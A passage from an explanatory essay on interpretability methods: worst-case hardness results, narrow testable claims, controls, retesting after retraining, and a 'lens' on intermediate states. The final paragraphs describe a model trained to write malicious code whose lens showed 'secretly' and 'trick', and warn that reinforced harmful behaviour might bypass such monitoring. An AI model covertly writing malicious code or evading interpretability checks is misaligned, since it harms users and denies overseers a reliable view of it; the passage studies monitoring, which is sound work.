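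These are worst-case results. The hardness proofs use networks specially built to encode other hard problems, and trained networks may be very different. Even the result about occasionally wrong algorithms concerns errors across all possible networks, not across those that training tends to produce. Verifiers often answer NP-complete questions about particular small networks.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about interpretability problems to assume anything more favourable. They also note that existing heuristics often find unfaithful or conflicting circuits. This fits their results, but a poor heuristic can also fail on an easy problem. Many heuristics are feasible to run because they are designed to establish less. For example, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates which activations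 depend on which others, and the computation it needs roughly quadruples when the number of locations doubles.

Someone who already has a specification and an alignment map can test them without searching for the smallest circuit. The hardness results then matter to them mainly if they want a guarantee over all inputs or need to show that no simpler circuit would work.

### What to ask of a developer now

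An evaluator can reasonably ask for a check of a narrow claim about a language model, such as "after layer 18, this model holds the sum of the month's number and the number of months to add", but not of everything the model does. A claim like "the model understands dates" is too vague for a test to show that it is false.

The claim should specify the set of inputs it covers. Feucht and colleagues used 288 questions, pairing each of the 12 months with each of 24 numbers of months to add. An average over such a set can hide a group of inputs on which the account is wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether the network's internal states on them are interchangeable, then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The evaluator should score the account on fresh inputs, because dropping the failures from the original set would automatically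 raise the score.

Controls should test the most likely alternative explanations. For a two-step question, one control is to swap the answer directly. Nanda's team discovered the problem with its apparent replication this way. Random directions of the same size, an untrained network and a rival specification help rule out other explanations.

The developer should repeat the tests after each retraining, because the layer, directions and neurons are specific to one set of weights. When Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, they found that reactions such as empathy and safety concerns had begun to appear in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. Repeating such a test can take little computing time. Nanda's team computed a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

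Nanda thinks there is compelling evidence that models store intermediate steps in a shared "cognitive space", and he expects the lens to help suggest why a model behaved strangely. In one case, a model received fabricated search results and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", which pointed to an explanation he says he would not have thought of. He is less confident that the lens can confirm an explanation, and expects many false positives.

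Barez and colleagues are more doubtful about safety, saying it isn't clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. Gurnee and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace, as practised tasks can, if training had reinforced it enough. But when they examined a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Testing the same model after progressively longer training would show whether those words disappear while the behaviour remains.
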